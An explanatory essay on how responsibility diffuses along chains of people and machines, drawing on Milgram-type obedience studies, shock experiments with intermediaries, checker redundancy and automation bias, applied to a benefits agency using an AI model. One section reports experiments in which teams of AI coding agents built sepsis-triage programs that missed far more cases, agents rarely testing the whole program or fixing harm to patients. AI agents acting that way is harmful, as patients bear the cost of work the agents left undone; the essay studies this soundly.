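The version in which 37 of 40 participants obeyed to the end is the most like a relay's job. The participant read out the word pairs, which the experiment needed, and someone posing as another participant gave the shocks. Haslam and colleagues surveyed ten social psychology textbooks and found that none recognised the effect of this indirectness, although the condition had the highest obedience rate in their analysis. The participant's position resembles the clerk's. The letters can't go out without the clerk, but someone else made the decision, and to refuse, the clerk would have to interrupt a process that is already running.

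Part of that result may be due to the two apparent colleagues who sat with the participant and went along with everything. In the version with audible screams, participants sat alone with the experimenter. A fairer comparison is the version in which participants operated the switch themselves while two colleagues urged them to obey, and 29 of 40 obeyed fully. By that measure, not having to press the switch accounts for about eight extra people rather than twelve, which is still a large difference.

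Haslam and colleagues also analysed 21 of the versions together, leaving out two in which going on meant disobeying the experimenter. Across the 21 versions, 323 of 740 participants (43.6%) went to the maximum. Haslam and colleagues coded each version on 14 features, such as how near the learner was and whether the experimenter stayed in the room. They then used logistic regression to estimate how each feature changed the odds of going to the maximum, holding the others constant. Eight features had an independent effect, including nearness and indirectness. The coefficient for indirectness implies that leaving the switch to someone else multiplied the odds by about nine. The range around this estimate, based on its standard error, is wide (about 2.5 to 34) because only one version, with 40 people, had this feature.

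Distance from the authority had the opposite effect. Fewer people continued when the experimenter left the room. Features on the experimenter's side explained about as much of the variation as features on the learner's side, so an account based only on distance from the victim leaves out about half of the explanation. In the agency, a caseworker who works from home is further from both the claimants and the director, and the experiments don't show which effect would be stronger.

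When two fellow teachers refused to go on in Milgram's experiment, only 4 of 40 participants obeyed to the end, although the learner remained in the other room. Obedience fell further than it did when Milgram made participants touch the learner. Explaining a harmful chain only by the relays' distance from the victim therefore overlooks whether they ever saw a colleague refuse.

### How far to trust the numbers

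Milgram added versions of his experiment as ideas occurred to him, so they don't systematically change one thing at a time. Haslam and colleagues note that the experimenter often went beyond his script in pressing people to continue, and that many participants seem to have doubted that the set-up was real. Nobody can now measure how much those doubts raised the obedience figures.

A related objection is that participants may not have thought the learner was in danger. The psychologist Don Mixon pointed out that the experimenter assured them the shocks were painful but not dangerous. *The Milgram Paradigm After 35 Years* (Blass, 1999) describes a study in which Mixon varied a written description of the procedure and asked readers to predict what people would do. None of the readers predicted full obedience when the description made the danger to the learner clear, but 90% did when it played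 down the signs of harm. The study measured predictions rather than behaviour, but it suggests that believing someone is at risk may matter more than hearing their voice.

If Mixon is right, Milgram's participants look less like torturers, but they may still resemble office workers. V. Lee Hamilton, whom Blass quotes, compared them to employees who make unsafe products and assume that the company wouldn't endanger customers for profit. A caseworker can likewise approve a list, assuming that the agency would never have bought a model that was wrong one time in ten. This trust creates informational distance even when the caseworker could read the audit on the shared drive.

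The age of the experiments is a smaller worry. Blass found practically no rank correlation between year and obedience rate across Milgram's standard versions and 14 replications from 1963 to 1985. A recent replication, *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025), stopped at 150 volts, and 36 of 40 people in the ordinary version got that far. It tested whether participants who taught the learner before testing him would be less willing to shock him, and the results partly supported this. The effect is in the same direction as in Milgram's little-known version with friends and relatives, where 3 of 20 participants continued to the end, and it concerns the relationship with the victim more than physical separation.

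### Transmitting an order and carrying it out

In Australia in 1974, Wesley Kilham and Leon Mann tested a role that Milgram's versions didn't give participants, passing the experimenter's orders to someone else. They compared these "transmitters" with "executants", who gave the shocks. The executants, 25 men and 25 women, received their orders from an actor they took for another participant. Blass reports that 28% of them went to the end (40% of the men and 16% of the women), the lowest rate he found for any standard version of the experiment.

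The transmitters obeyed more than the executants. *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* (Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues, 2022) cites the study as evidence that being an intermediary increases obedience to orders to hurt someone. The study is the obvious experimental support for Bauman, since both groups contributed to the same shock but only the executants had to deliver it.

Another possible explanation is that executants may have refused more because their orders came from an apparent equal and so carried less weight, while transmitters took orders from a scientist. Milgram's results count somewhat against this, because 11 of 20 people still went to the maximum when he put an apparent fellow participant in charge of the shock levels. But the difficulty of separating the two explanations matters for AI. A caseworker who receives a recommendation directly from a system that the agency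 presents as expert is like the transmitter in both respects, being further from the person harmed and closer to the apparent authority.

An unpublished study by Shelton (1982), which Blass also describes, raises doubts about whether distance is the whole explanation. Shelton had 24 people read a detailed account of Milgram's experiment and then put each in charge of a similar one, overseeing a teacher who gave shocks to a learner. They knew that the learner was an actor, but not that the teacher was one too. As the voltage rose, the teacher became anxious and angry, complained of stomach pains, came close to tears and begged them to stop. Even so, 22 of the 24 told the teacher to continue to 450 volts.

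These participants were hurting the teacher, who was pleading with them directly. They had just read about the situation and had every reason to recognise it. The study shows that people in the middle of a chain can keep pressing the person below them while that person is obviously distressed. It can't show whether nearness made a difference, because Shelton had no comparison group in which the teacher was further away.

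### Real shocks for five cents

Milgram's learners were actors, and modern ethics committees wouldn't allow his procedure. The neuroscientist Emilie Caspar and her collaborators use a milder procedure that causes real pain. Volunteers agree to receive electric shocks calibrated to their own pain threshold, and the person who sends a shock earns €0.05 for it. Participants take turns in the roles, so they know what the shocks feel like.

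In *Only giving orders?* (Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard, 2018), groups of three women took turns as commander, agent and victim. They gave an average of 29.2 shocks in 60 trials as agents with a free choice and ordered 31.6 as commanders, a small but statistically significant difference. When free to choose, they rated their responsibility at 89% as agents and 81.5% as commanders, but the two ratings didn't differ reliably. Agents under orders rated theirs at 41%.

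The 2022 experiments added the intermediary, the position that matters most here. Participants commanded a human agent, commanded a robot, or passed the experimenter's orders to a human agent as intermediaries. Commanders could order as many shocks as they liked in 60 trials. Intermediaries heard an order to shock on 30 of their 60 trials and an order not to shock on the other 30. Everyone watched live video of the victim's hand, where a muscle twitched with each shock.

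| | Brain scanner study | EEG study |
|---|---|---|
| Shocks when free to command a human | 24.3 of 60 trials | 22.5 of 60 trials |
| Shocks when free to command a robot | 24.1 of 60 trials | 22.6 of 60 trials |
| Shocks as an intermediary, with 30 ordered | 24.6 | 27.5 |
| Felt responsibility, commanding a human | 81% | 76% |
| Felt responsibility, commanding a robot | 82% | 86% |
| Felt responsibility as an intermediary | 56% | 56% |

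Intermediaries sent significantly more shocks than free commanders in the EEG study, but not in the scanner study. Even the EEG result is hard to interpret, because the experimenter chose to order 30 shocks. If the experimenter had ordered ten, obedient intermediaries would have sent fewer than the commanders, but this wouldn't have shown that they were less willing to cause harm. The figure of 27.5 also includes a few shocks that the experimenter hadn't ordered, since three participants disobeyed both by withholding ordered shocks and by sending extra ones.

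The variation between people is more informative. Some free commanders ordered no shocks at all, while others ordered one on every trial. In the EEG study, the spread among intermediaries was less than half as wide, because most of them did roughly what they were told. Considerate and harsh people behaved much more alike in that role. Hiring compassionate caseworkers would therefore do almost no good in the benefits agency if their only job was to forward the list.

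It didn't remove the difference completely. In the EEG study, 10 of 48 participants reported refusing to relay a shock at least some of the time for the victim's sake, as did 10 of 40 in the scanner study, which is more than a fifth overall. But they gave up only a few cents by refusing and had no job to lose.

In both studies, people in the middle of the chain felt much less responsible than people who chose, even though both groups pressed the same button and saw the same hand. In the EEG study, free commanders who felt more responsible ordered fewer shocks. This is a correlation, so the feeling may have restrained them, or those who had ordered few shocks may have found it easier to accept responsibility for them.

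### What the brain measures add

Caspar and colleagues wanted to know whether intermediaries also react less to the victim's pain. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity, to compare trials on which participants saw a shock with trials on which they saw none. Regions that respond to one's own pain, including the anterior cingulate cortex and the insula, also responded to the victim's shock. They then scored each person's whole pattern of activity against a "signature" that earlier researchers had developed from people looking at pictures of injured body parts.

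The study found no difference between commanders and intermediaries on either measure. But with 23 usable participants, an effect had to be very large for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it, so smaller effects may have gone unnoticed. The analysis also excluded 12 people because they had delivered too few shocks to average over, so the results about empathy leave out the most reluctant participants.

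The evidence that remote positions dull the response comes from a comparison with a separate experiment, in which other people pressed the shock button themselves. The response was stronger in people who freely chose and delivered the shock than in intermediaries, who did neither. Comparing intermediaries with people who pressed the button under orders isolates the effect of delivery, but the result was inconclusive. The comparison between commanders and agents who chose freely was also inconclusive. Only one of six such tests was significant, and it would not remain so after a strict correction for running six.

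A whole-brain analysis showed more activity in free agents than in free commanders, in areas that researchers have linked to empathy and social perception. Some of those areas also respond when people make or watch hand movements, and agents had just moved a hand to cause the shock. Caspar and colleagues warn against inferring a mental state directly from activity in a brain region.

The second study used electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages at the scalp and gives much more precise timing. The P3, a brain wave that appears about 400 milliseconds after an event, was larger when participants saw a shock. The shock increased it by about the same amount in intermediaries (5.4 microvolts) and people commanding a human (5.1), but by 8.5 in people commanding a robot. A third study, with 20 people in the final analysis, used only a robot, and there the increase was 4.2 microvolts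 for commanders and 2.0 for intermediaries. Caspar and colleagues suggest that people react more to the pain they cause when no other human can carry the responsibility.

The 2018 and 2022 experiments also measured the *sense of agency*, the feeling of being the author of an action. People usually underestimate the time between their own voluntary act and its result, so longer estimates suggest a weaker sense of agency. In 2018, agents estimated 437 milliseconds when they chose freely and 487 when they obeyed. Commanders estimated about the same interval when they gave the orders as when they merely watched. In 2022, commanders' and intermediaries' estimates didn't differ. Since nobody in that study gave the shock personally, this could mean that both groups felt like authors of the action or that neither did. The 2018 results make it more likely that neither did.

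On the evidence so far, being in the middle of a chain clearly changes what people do and how responsible they say they feel, but it is much less certain whether it changes how they react to pain.

### Machines at the wrong end of the chain

Most of this evidence concerns orders from humans rather than AI. The participants in Milgram's, Kilham and Mann's, and Caspar's studies all took their instructions from a person. The only machine in these studies is the robot that carried out the commanders' orders, whereas at the benefits agency a model makes recommendations and people carry them out. In the EEG study, but not in the scanner study, people felt more responsible when a robot executed their order. That finding can't show how they would feel when a machine gives the order.

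An AI score also differs from an order because it usually gives an estimate of risk and leaves the official formally free to disagree, whereas Milgram's experimenter told participants that they had to go on. The caseworker has more freedom in that respect, but Milgram's participants could see whom they were hurting, or at least knew what each switch was supposed to do. The apparent harm also followed within seconds, so the experiments provide almost no evidence about harm that arrives three weeks later.

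### Helping a cause

Milgram eventually explained obedience by what he called the *agentic state*, in which a person feels responsible to the authority for doing the task well but stops feeling responsible for its effects. The psychologists Alex Haslam and Stephen Reicher reject this explanation. They argue for *engaged followership*, in which people continue because they identify with the experimenter's scientific project and think it justifies an unpleasant task. (Nick Haslam, who led the synthesis of Milgram's versions, is a different psychologist and takes no position on the dispute.) *Shock Treatment*, which restages the experiments, connects engaged followership to the research on Nazi officials who believed in what they were doing and pursued it with initiative.

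Some of Haslam and Reicher's evidence comes from Milgram's archive at Yale, which held participants' answers to a questionnaire he sent them after the experiment. According to The American Scholar's *New Insight on a Famous Study*, 44% of those who replied were "very glad" to have taken part, and 64% said it hadn't bothered them at all once it was over. Haslam and Reicher take such answers as a sign that people believed they had helped science. But Milgram sent the questionnaire with a report that explained the deception and why it was necessary. By then the participants knew they had hurt nobody and had just read that the study was valuable, so their answers are weak evidence of what they felt during the experiment.

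Blass's own experiment is weaker evidence against engaged followership than it first appears. He showed students a film of one of Milgram's participants and asked them to rank six reasons why the man kept going. They ranked the experimenter's expertise first, his legitimate authority second, and identification last by a wide margin. But the identification option described the man as admiring the experimenter and wanting to be like him, whereas Haslam and Reicher mean commitment to the project. The option closest to their meaning was that the man thought the study had value and his cooperation was important. It came fourth, and its average rank didn't differ significantly from those of the top three. The students were also guessing about someone else's motives some 30 years after the event.

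According to Macquarie University's *Psychologists say Milgram's famous experiment on obedience to authority has been misunderstood*, the theory leads Reicher to ask whether researchers should protect participants' wellbeing by letting them think that harming others is acceptable in a good cause. This comes close to what Adams and Balfour call moral inversion, except that the participants left content.

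For relays of AI outputs, the theory predicts that belief in the programme will matter more than distance from the claimants. A caseworker who thinks each stop protects money for people in need will approve the list readily, and may continue to after meeting some of the claimants. One who thinks the programme is an attack on the poor will look for reasons to refuse, however near or far the claimants are. The theory also implies that a message such as "the system requires approval" would get less cooperation than one about the good the work does, because people follow a cause more willingly than a command. Bauman's account predicts instead that both caseworkers will find it easier to approve a wrongful stop when the claimant is only a row in a list.

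An agency could test these predictions against each other. It would first ask its caseworkers how strongly they support the programme, then give them all the same facts about each claimant, including any hospital stay. Half would also see a photograph of the claimant and hear a short recording of the claimant describing what happened. If the photograph and voice reduced wrongful approvals among supporters and sceptics alike, distance would be the better explanation. If approvals depended mostly on support for the programme, contact with claimants would be a weak remedy, and the agency would have to examine what it tells staff about the purpose of their work.

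## Dividing one decision among many people

Having more people check the benefits agency's recommendations helps catch the 100 wrong ones only if the checkers don't leave the work to one another. Each added checker also gives an investigator one more person to question.

### Whom outsiders can hold responsible

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands and rejected the usual answers, which blame either whoever is at the top or the organisation as a whole. He preferred to judge each official by what that person caused and could have done differently. Blaming only the agency for a wrong letter treats an analyst who warned about the error rate the same as a caseworker who never opened a file.

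In *Designing Responsibility* (2017), Thompson argues that investigators can trace individual responsibility further than most people assume by rejecting some familiar excuses. One is "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." This is often true in an office, where one caseworker can easily replace another, but if it excuses the caseworker, it also excuses every possible replacement, and nobody is responsible. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause of harm if the harm would not have happened without it, assuming nobody else had done enough to cause the same harm.

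He also advises investigators to describe outcomes narrowly. They can easily identify who approved a particular stop without opening the medical file, while it is hard to say who caused "the agency's mistreatment of sick people". He doesn't accept ignorance as an excuse for executives who couldn't foresee a particular mistake but should have known that such mistakes were likely.

Even so, Thompson concedes that the harm can exceed what investigators can fairly blame on individuals. A caseworker's moment of inattention and an analyst's missing note are small faults, but together they can cause a claimant to lose her home. Braham and van Hees describe a related difficulty, the fragmentation of responsibility, in which different people are responsible for different features of an outcome. The analyst might answer for the error rate, the caseworker for the unopened file and the clerk for a confusing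 letter. The claimant would then have three partial explanations for why she lost her income.

The American commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 chose not to blame individuals. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, criticises its report for listing failures to share information and pool analysis without identifying who should have done either. One of the commission's co-chairs later said that a list of bad actors would have destroyed its credibility, which may well be true. But officials who wanted to prevent a repeat couldn't learn from the report whose jobs they needed to change.

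The problem of many hands makes it hard for outsiders, such as a court or a claimant, to know whom to hold responsible. The people doing the work are also affected, through diffusion of responsibility. In John Darley and Bibb Latané's 1968 experiment, students heard someone on an intercom apparently having a seizure. Of those who believed they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening.

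Sharing a decision can make each person less careful, and it can make it harder to identify who is responsible. Either effect can occur without the other. If a log shows that one caseworker made the final decision, an investigator knows whom to ask, even if the caseworker only skimmed the file because three colleagues would also see it. Four people might also read every file carefully and still miss a hospital stay that nobody recorded. The claimant would then struggle to find anyone to hold responsible, although none of the four had left the work to the others. In practice, as Thompson observes, people who share a task are less likely to see their own part in the harm, and others are less likely to hold them responsible for it.

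### How many errors get past three checkers

Engineers install duplicate parts because independent failures rarely coincide. If a part fails one time in ten, two such parts fail together one time in a hundred, and three fail together one time in a thousand. The same multiplication works for people. If each of *n* checkers independently catches a share *c* of the errors that reach them, the number of wrong letters that go out is:

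100 × (1 − *c*)ⁿ

| Checkers | Each catches 70% | Each catches 20% | Half the errors are invisible, each catches 70% of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 80 | 65 |
| 2 | 9 | 64 | 54.5 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 51.2 | 51.4 |

If one attentive checker misses 30 of 100 errors, three attentive checkers together miss about 3. But if each relies on the others and catches only 20%, the three together miss about 51, more than one attentive checker would. Three less attentive checkers still do better than one attentive checker as long as each catches more than about a third of the errors.

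Invisible errors are a harder problem. Suppose half of the errors depend on facts, such as a hospital stay, that don't appear on the screen all three checkers use. At least 50 wrong letters would then go out, no matter how many checkers the agency hired or how hard they worked. The agency would do better to give one of the three access to hospital records. If that person caught 70% of all errors, about 16 wrong letters would go out instead of 51.

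The calculation also suggests why people near the end of a chain might stop looking. The first attentive checker reads 1,000 files and finds 70 errors. If nobody reverses a correct recommendation, 909 files reach the third checker, and only nine of them are wrong. At nine minutes a file, the third checker would need about 136 hours to find six errors. That person could reasonably conclude that the work is pointless, but would be right only if the first two checkers were still reading the files.

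The political scientist Scott Sagan calculated that if each additional person reduces everyone's reliability by about 15%, crews of two or three still do better than one person, but larger crews eventually do worse.

### Two people watching the same machine

Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), who report Sagan's calculation in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, tested how much less people check when someone else is checking too. They had 36 people, nearly all students, work for 48 minutes in a simulated chemical plant control room. Alongside two other tasks, participants monitored an automated system that reported on reaction chambers 144 times, and they could check each report by clicking on two readings. Some worked alone, while others learned that a partner at the next workstation was monitoring the same system and that a report would count as checked for both if either of them checked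 it.

People working alone fully checked 112 reports on average, while people with a partner checked 85. The gap grew during the session as lone participants began checking slightly more and paired participants slightly less. Together, partners covered 125 reports, which wasn't significantly more than one person covered alone, though with so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest gain. If both partners had checked as often as the lone participants did, and independently of each other, they would have covered about 137. On that estimate, sharing the task removed about half the benefit of a second person.

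Psychologists call this loss of effort on shared work *social loafing*. Paired participants knew they weren't solely responsible, but their ratings of their motivation and liability didn't differ significantly from those of people working alone. So if an agency asked its staff whether they still took their checks seriously, people who had begun to check less might sincerely say yes.

The automation in that experiment never failed, so the experiment couldn't show whether less checking led to more missed failures. Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two experiments that measured this. When people with a partner expected the experimenters to evaluate only the team, each found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the two together found no more than one person did. If partners miss different failures, they should still find more together than one person alone,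 unless that person already finds nearly 90%. The result therefore suggests that either lone participants missed very little or partners tended to miss the same failures.

The loafing disappeared when partners expected feedback on their individual performance. They then monitored about as well as people working alone, and having two of them became an advantage. A second person can therefore help, but a benefits agency that records only whether a case has two signatures leaves out whether each signer expected individual feedback.

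Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) replaced the human partner with a robot. People searched circuit boards for defects, either alone or after a robot had inspected the boards and marked any defects it found. Those who worked after the robot still searched almost all of each board, but they found fewer of the defects it had missed. Apparently they kept looking but paid less attention. A manager who tracked only the time spent on each file would not notice this. The effect overlaps with automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation instead of checking for oneself.

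### When refusing seems pointless

The monitoring experiments concern effort, and nobody in them had to choose whether to do harm. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, studied people who knew exactly what they might be causing. Each participant could take €10 and have a healthy laboratory mouse gassed, or give up the money and save it. Others made the same choice in groups of eight, with eight mice, and all the mice died if even one person took the money. A person is *pivotal* if their own choice decides the outcome. In the groups, a participant was pivotal only if the other seven all refused the money. (The mice were surplus animals that the laboratory would otherwise have killed, as participants learned afterwards.)

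In a working-paper version, Falk and Szech (2017) report that 46.0% of the 124 people who decided alone took the money, compared with 58.6% of the 128 who decided in groups. Every mouse in the group condition died, mostly because a group could save its mice only if all eight members refused the money. Even if people in groups had refused as often as people deciding alone, fewer than one group in a hundred would have saved its mice.

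To explain the higher rate in groups, Falk and Szech suppose that people take the money when

*u* > *p* × *c*

where *u* is the value of the money to them, *p* is the chance that they are pivotal and *c* is the moral cost of the deaths. Suppose that someone would need at least €20 to kill one mouse and €60 to kill eight. Alone, this person is certainly pivotal and refuses €10. In a group where they see only a 10% chance of being pivotal, the expected cost falls to €6 and they accept.

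Participants' beliefs fitted this explanation. Of the 17 group members who guessed that nobody else would take the money, only one took it. People might have adjusted their guesses to excuse what they had just done, but uninvolved observers gave similar estimates when Falk and Szech paid them for accurate predictions about a later version of the experiment. About 18% of those who thought they had no chance of being pivotal still refused, presumably because they thought it wrong to take part even when it made no difference.

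The later version is closer to the benefits chain, because some groups decided one person at a time. Participants could keep €10 or give it up so that €15 went to a charity for children with cancer, but if anyone in a group kept the money, the group's entire €120 donation was lost. Of the people deciding alone, 39.7% kept the money. The share was 58.3% in groups that decided simultaneously and 72.1% in groups that decided in turn, although the difference between the two kinds of group wasn't statistically significant. People early in the sequence behaved much like people deciding alone. Once someone had kept the money, almost everyone after them did the same.

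Groups became more selfish with experience. In a surprise second round, the share of people who kept the money rose by 12.5 percentage points when groups decided simultaneously and by 14.2 points when they decided in turn, but barely changed among people deciding alone. Staff who have seen their objections fail may also become more selfish, though a two-round laboratory experiment is weak evidence of how people change over a career.

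The participants relied on the excuse that Thompson rejects, and in most groups it was factually correct. Thompson answers that everyone who took the money counts as a cause. That establishes who is to blame, but it gives a person who cares only about results no reason to refuse the money.

### When some of the hands are AI

Companies now also divide tasks among AI agents, which are language models that can use tools such as a programming environment. *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that teams of agents can behave worse than a single agent running on the same model. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) then investigated why.

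In one task, either a single agent or a team of nine wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep average cost to $1,000 per patient, but the data made it impossible to do both. The single agent had to face this conflict itself. In the team, a manager agent split the work into eight pieces and gave each to a different coding agent.

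With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the teams' programs had a sepsis detection rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. Srinivasan and colleagues had another model check the transcripts for three behaviours by any agent: testing the complete program, noticing harm to patients and trying to fix it. With Mythos Preview, all three happened less often in teams. Across the five models, these behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap.

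The experimenters didn't control whether agents tested or fixed anything, so that figure doesn't prove that diffusion caused 84% of the harm. The model that read the transcripts also had each program's results, which may have biased its findings, although it had to support each one with a quotation. In a second task, a news recommender that had to limit misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. All five models belong to Anthropic's Claude family.

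Adding reviewers didn't reliably close the gap in either task, even when they were told to look for safety problems. Combining a written safety specification with one agent who had authority to fix any part of the program worked best. Srinivasan and colleagues also point out that staying within an assigned task can be sensible, since an agent that ignores its limits may cause other harm. A clerk who rewrote caseworkers' decisions before mailing them would cause similar trouble.

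The agents' behaviour resembles diffusion of responsibility in people, but the experiment gives no reason to think that they felt less responsible, or felt anything. A narrow job description may be enough to produce the pattern, so an agency that replaces tired caseworkers with software may still have the same problem.

The arithmetic of repeated checks also applies to AI, but independent checks are harder to get. Three copies of one model reading the same file will probably miss many of the same errors, which puts them closer to the last column of the table than to the first. Like the third checker, a human who checks after them has few errors left to find and good reason to expect none.

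AI links also make Thompson's problem worse, because they contribute to the outcome but can't lose a job or compensate a claimant. They often belong to different companies. Anita Srinivasan (2026), writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, notes that one agent may now split a request among specialised agents from several firms, and argues that the liability rules under development still assume a single agent.

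### Many hands as a safeguard

Every person in a chain can also refuse, and harmful projects have usually needed many people to go along with them. Anthropic makes this argument in its January 2026 constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave. People who tried to seize power illegitimately needed soldiers, officials and citizens to cooperate, and enough refusals could stop them. Advanced AI could remove this check by doing these people's work. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to think of itself as one of these "many hands" and to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought made a similar argument about coups in 2025.

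On this view, an agency that automates the clerk's job loses a safeguard even if the clerk has never caught an error. The clerk might have refused to post letters under a plainly cruel policy, but the software will post anything unless someone has designed it to refuse.

*Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a commentary in the California Law Review, finds it most striking that the constitution actively encourages refusal. The Integrity Institute's *When Constitutional AI Outpaces the Technology* objects to giving Claude the discretion of a senior professional. Society trusts professionals with discretion partly because they can lose their licence or be sued, and Claude can't. This objection is strong against letting an AI make difficult judgements on its own authority, but weaker against letting it refuse to take part in a coup, because the person who wanted the help can still look for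 it elsewhere.

Another weakness is that copies of a model tend to make the same choice. Suppose a project needs 20 people, any of whom could stop it, and each independently has a 5% chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is 64%. If 20 copies of one model do the work instead and all respond alike, that chance is only 5%. But if the model reliably refused, every copy would refuse, which would be a very strong safeguard, so a great deal depends on how one company trained the model.

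The rules of the chain also determine whether a refusal stops anything. In Falk and Szech's mouse experiment, one willing person was enough to kill all of a group's mice. If one refusal had been enough to save them, and people had made the same choices, more than 98% of the groups would have saved their mice. One refusal is enough at the benefits agency if any of its four staff can block a letter for good. But if the system sends a blocked file to another caseworker, the agency works like the actual experiment. Even if 40 of its 50 caseworkers refused to sign, it could send everything to the other ten.

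To refuse, a person also needs to know what the work is for. A soldier ordered to fire on peaceful protesters can see what the order means, but a caseworker who sees only "95, non-compliant" can't tell that it describes a woman in hospital. People also refuse more readily after seeing others refuse, as Milgram's participants did, so a chain that keeps its members apart or hides their objections from one another loses much of the protection that involving many people could give.

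Giving everyone a veto has drawbacks too. If each of the four staff mistakenly blocked 5% of the 900 correct stops that reached them, about 167 would fail. An official who simply disliked the law could also use the veto to obstruct it. Anthropic tries to limit such problems by telling Claude to prefer raising concerns or declining to more drastic action, partly because Claude often lacks context and can repeat a mistake across many conversations. It also says Claude needn't "be the line of defense against every possible error". That is reasonable if the other defences work, but each of the three checkers who catch only 20% of the errors also believes that they can rely on the others.

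## Whether the reviewer changes the outcome

A reviewer with no colleagues to rely on can still rely on the machine instead of checking the evidence. This automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows bad advice despite available evidence against it, as when the caseworker stops a payment even though the claimant's hospital letter is in the file. In an error of omission, a person does nothing because the machine raised no alarm. The claimant who scores 10 and receives too little money may be harmed by this second kind of error, since nobody thinks to look at her file.

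### Why reviewers defer

Professionals are susceptible too. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites research on London police officers who used live facial recognition and judged its matches correct about three times as often as they were. Training helps somewhat, but Green reports that the bias persists even when people are explicitly told to verify the machine's output. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* describes a 2016 experiment in which every participant followed a robot guide through a simulated fire, ignoring a clearly marked exit, even though the robot had malfunctioned earlier. People who think a building is on fire have little time to weigh evidence, so the result probably applies more to emergencies than to office work.

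Office workers are short of time in a different way. Suppose a single caseworker at the benefits agency has 120 hours a month, after meetings and other duties, to review all 1,000 recommendations. That leaves 7.2 minutes a case, far more than the seconds that some insurers and armies have reportedly allowed. The caseworker can read a short file in 7.2 minutes, but probably can't phone a hospital and wait for an answer.

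A reviewer also has little to notice when the machine is usually right. At 7.2 minutes a case and one error in ten, the caseworker meets an error about every 72 minutes. If the vendor reduces the error rate to one in a hundred, the caseworker meets one about every 12 hours. The better model harms far fewer people, but those it does harm depend on a reviewer who has spent a day and a half of work finding nothing wrong. People become worse at spotting problems during passive monitoring, a decline psychologists call the *vigilance decrement*. Htin's example is the 2021 crash of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182, in which the automatic throttle malfunctioned and the pilots failed to check the engine instruments for several minutes. Htin also blames a lack of practice in recognising that kind of failure, and the two causes can't be separated using a single crash.

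Experiments by Spatola suggest that the design of the tool affects how quickly this happens. Tools that gave people direct answers, rather than helping them think a problem through, led to greater reliance over time. When such a tool later gave wrong guidance, the people who had come to rely on it were worse at spotting even obvious errors. An agency that judged the tool by how fast staff cleared cases would have counted the early period as a success. Spatola also found that advice from human experts influences people more than advice from algorithms, so a caseworker who defers to the model might defer even more to a senior colleague.

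Many procedures make disagreeing more work than agreeing. At the benefits agency, the caseworker might approve a stop with one click but have to write a justification for reversing it. If each justification takes 20 minutes, a caseworker who finds all 100 errors spends 33 hours writing justifications and has 5.2 minutes left to read each file. One who approves everything still has the full 7.2 minutes per file but doesn't need to use them. The agency could instead require a reason for every decision that takes two minutes to write. The paperwork would take the same 33 hours, but a caseworker would no longer save time by agreeing.

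Deferring isn't always a mistake. If the caseworker's own judgement were right in only 80% of these cases, claimants and taxpayers would do better overall if the caseworker signed the model's list, which is right in 90%. Some people err in the other direction and ignore a tool after seeing it make mistakes, even when it is more accurate than they are, which is called *algorithm aversion*. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) observes that most research on automation bias concerns diagnosis, such as reading cockpit instruments, where there is a fact to discover, while research on algorithm aversion mostly concerns forecasts of what people will do. Deciding whether a claimant had a good reason to miss an interview is diagnosis, but deciding whether a prisoner will reoffend is forecasting, so the same reviewer might defer too much in the first job and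 too little in the second.

### What 274 drone overseers did

One way to protect a tired reviewer from choosing badly is to remove the bad choices. Faas and colleagues tested this with 274 people who watched ten short films from a simulated delivery drone. In each film the drone got into trouble, for instance because of bad weather, and six possible actions appeared on the screen. Participants had up to seven seconds to pick one or reject them all. A simulated AI left all six actions selectable for one group and greyed out some for the others, leaving four, two or one. In the first nine films, the right action was among those left. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that all participants would experience at least one.

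People who could select only one action felt less morally responsible for a crash than people in each of the other groups. They also felt they had known less and contributed less to the outcome. The groups with two, four and six actions didn't differ reliably in how responsible they felt, so even one alternative seems to have been enough to preserve the feeling.

Accuracy followed the same pattern in reverse. The group with one action chose correctly more often than the others, and faster. The groups with two, four and six actions were about equally accurate, even though a guess between two is more likely to be right than a guess among six. This is probably because the AI removed the most unsuitable actions first, and participants would have avoided most of those anyway.

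The improvement therefore appeared only when participants had nothing left to decide, and it came entirely from the AI. An operator who cared only about avoiding crashes could have let the AI act without them. Keeping a participant there with one button adds a person who doesn't feel responsible and has good reason not to. Giving participants a real choice restores the feeling of responsibility but leads to more crashes. Faas and colleagues ask whether the law should require human oversight at all in a situation like this, where the human doesn't make the safest design any safer.

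The dilemma is sharpest when the machine is always right, as it was in the nine films that counted towards accuracy. It is less sharp with a benefits model that is wrong one time in ten. A caseworker with a single button would send out all 100 wrong letters, and the experiment can't show how many a caseworker with more options would have stopped. Participants could always reject everything, but they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because doing nothing wouldn't have saved the drone.

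The tenth film also gives reason to doubt that feeling responsible is evidence of real control. Nobody in any group could have prevented that crash, yet people with two or more actions felt more responsible for it. This may be partly because they had made more mistakes earlier and were thinking of crashes that really were their fault. Even so, a designer could probably keep a caseworker feeling responsible by offering "stop now" and "stop at the end of the month", neither of which would help a claimant who is owed the money.

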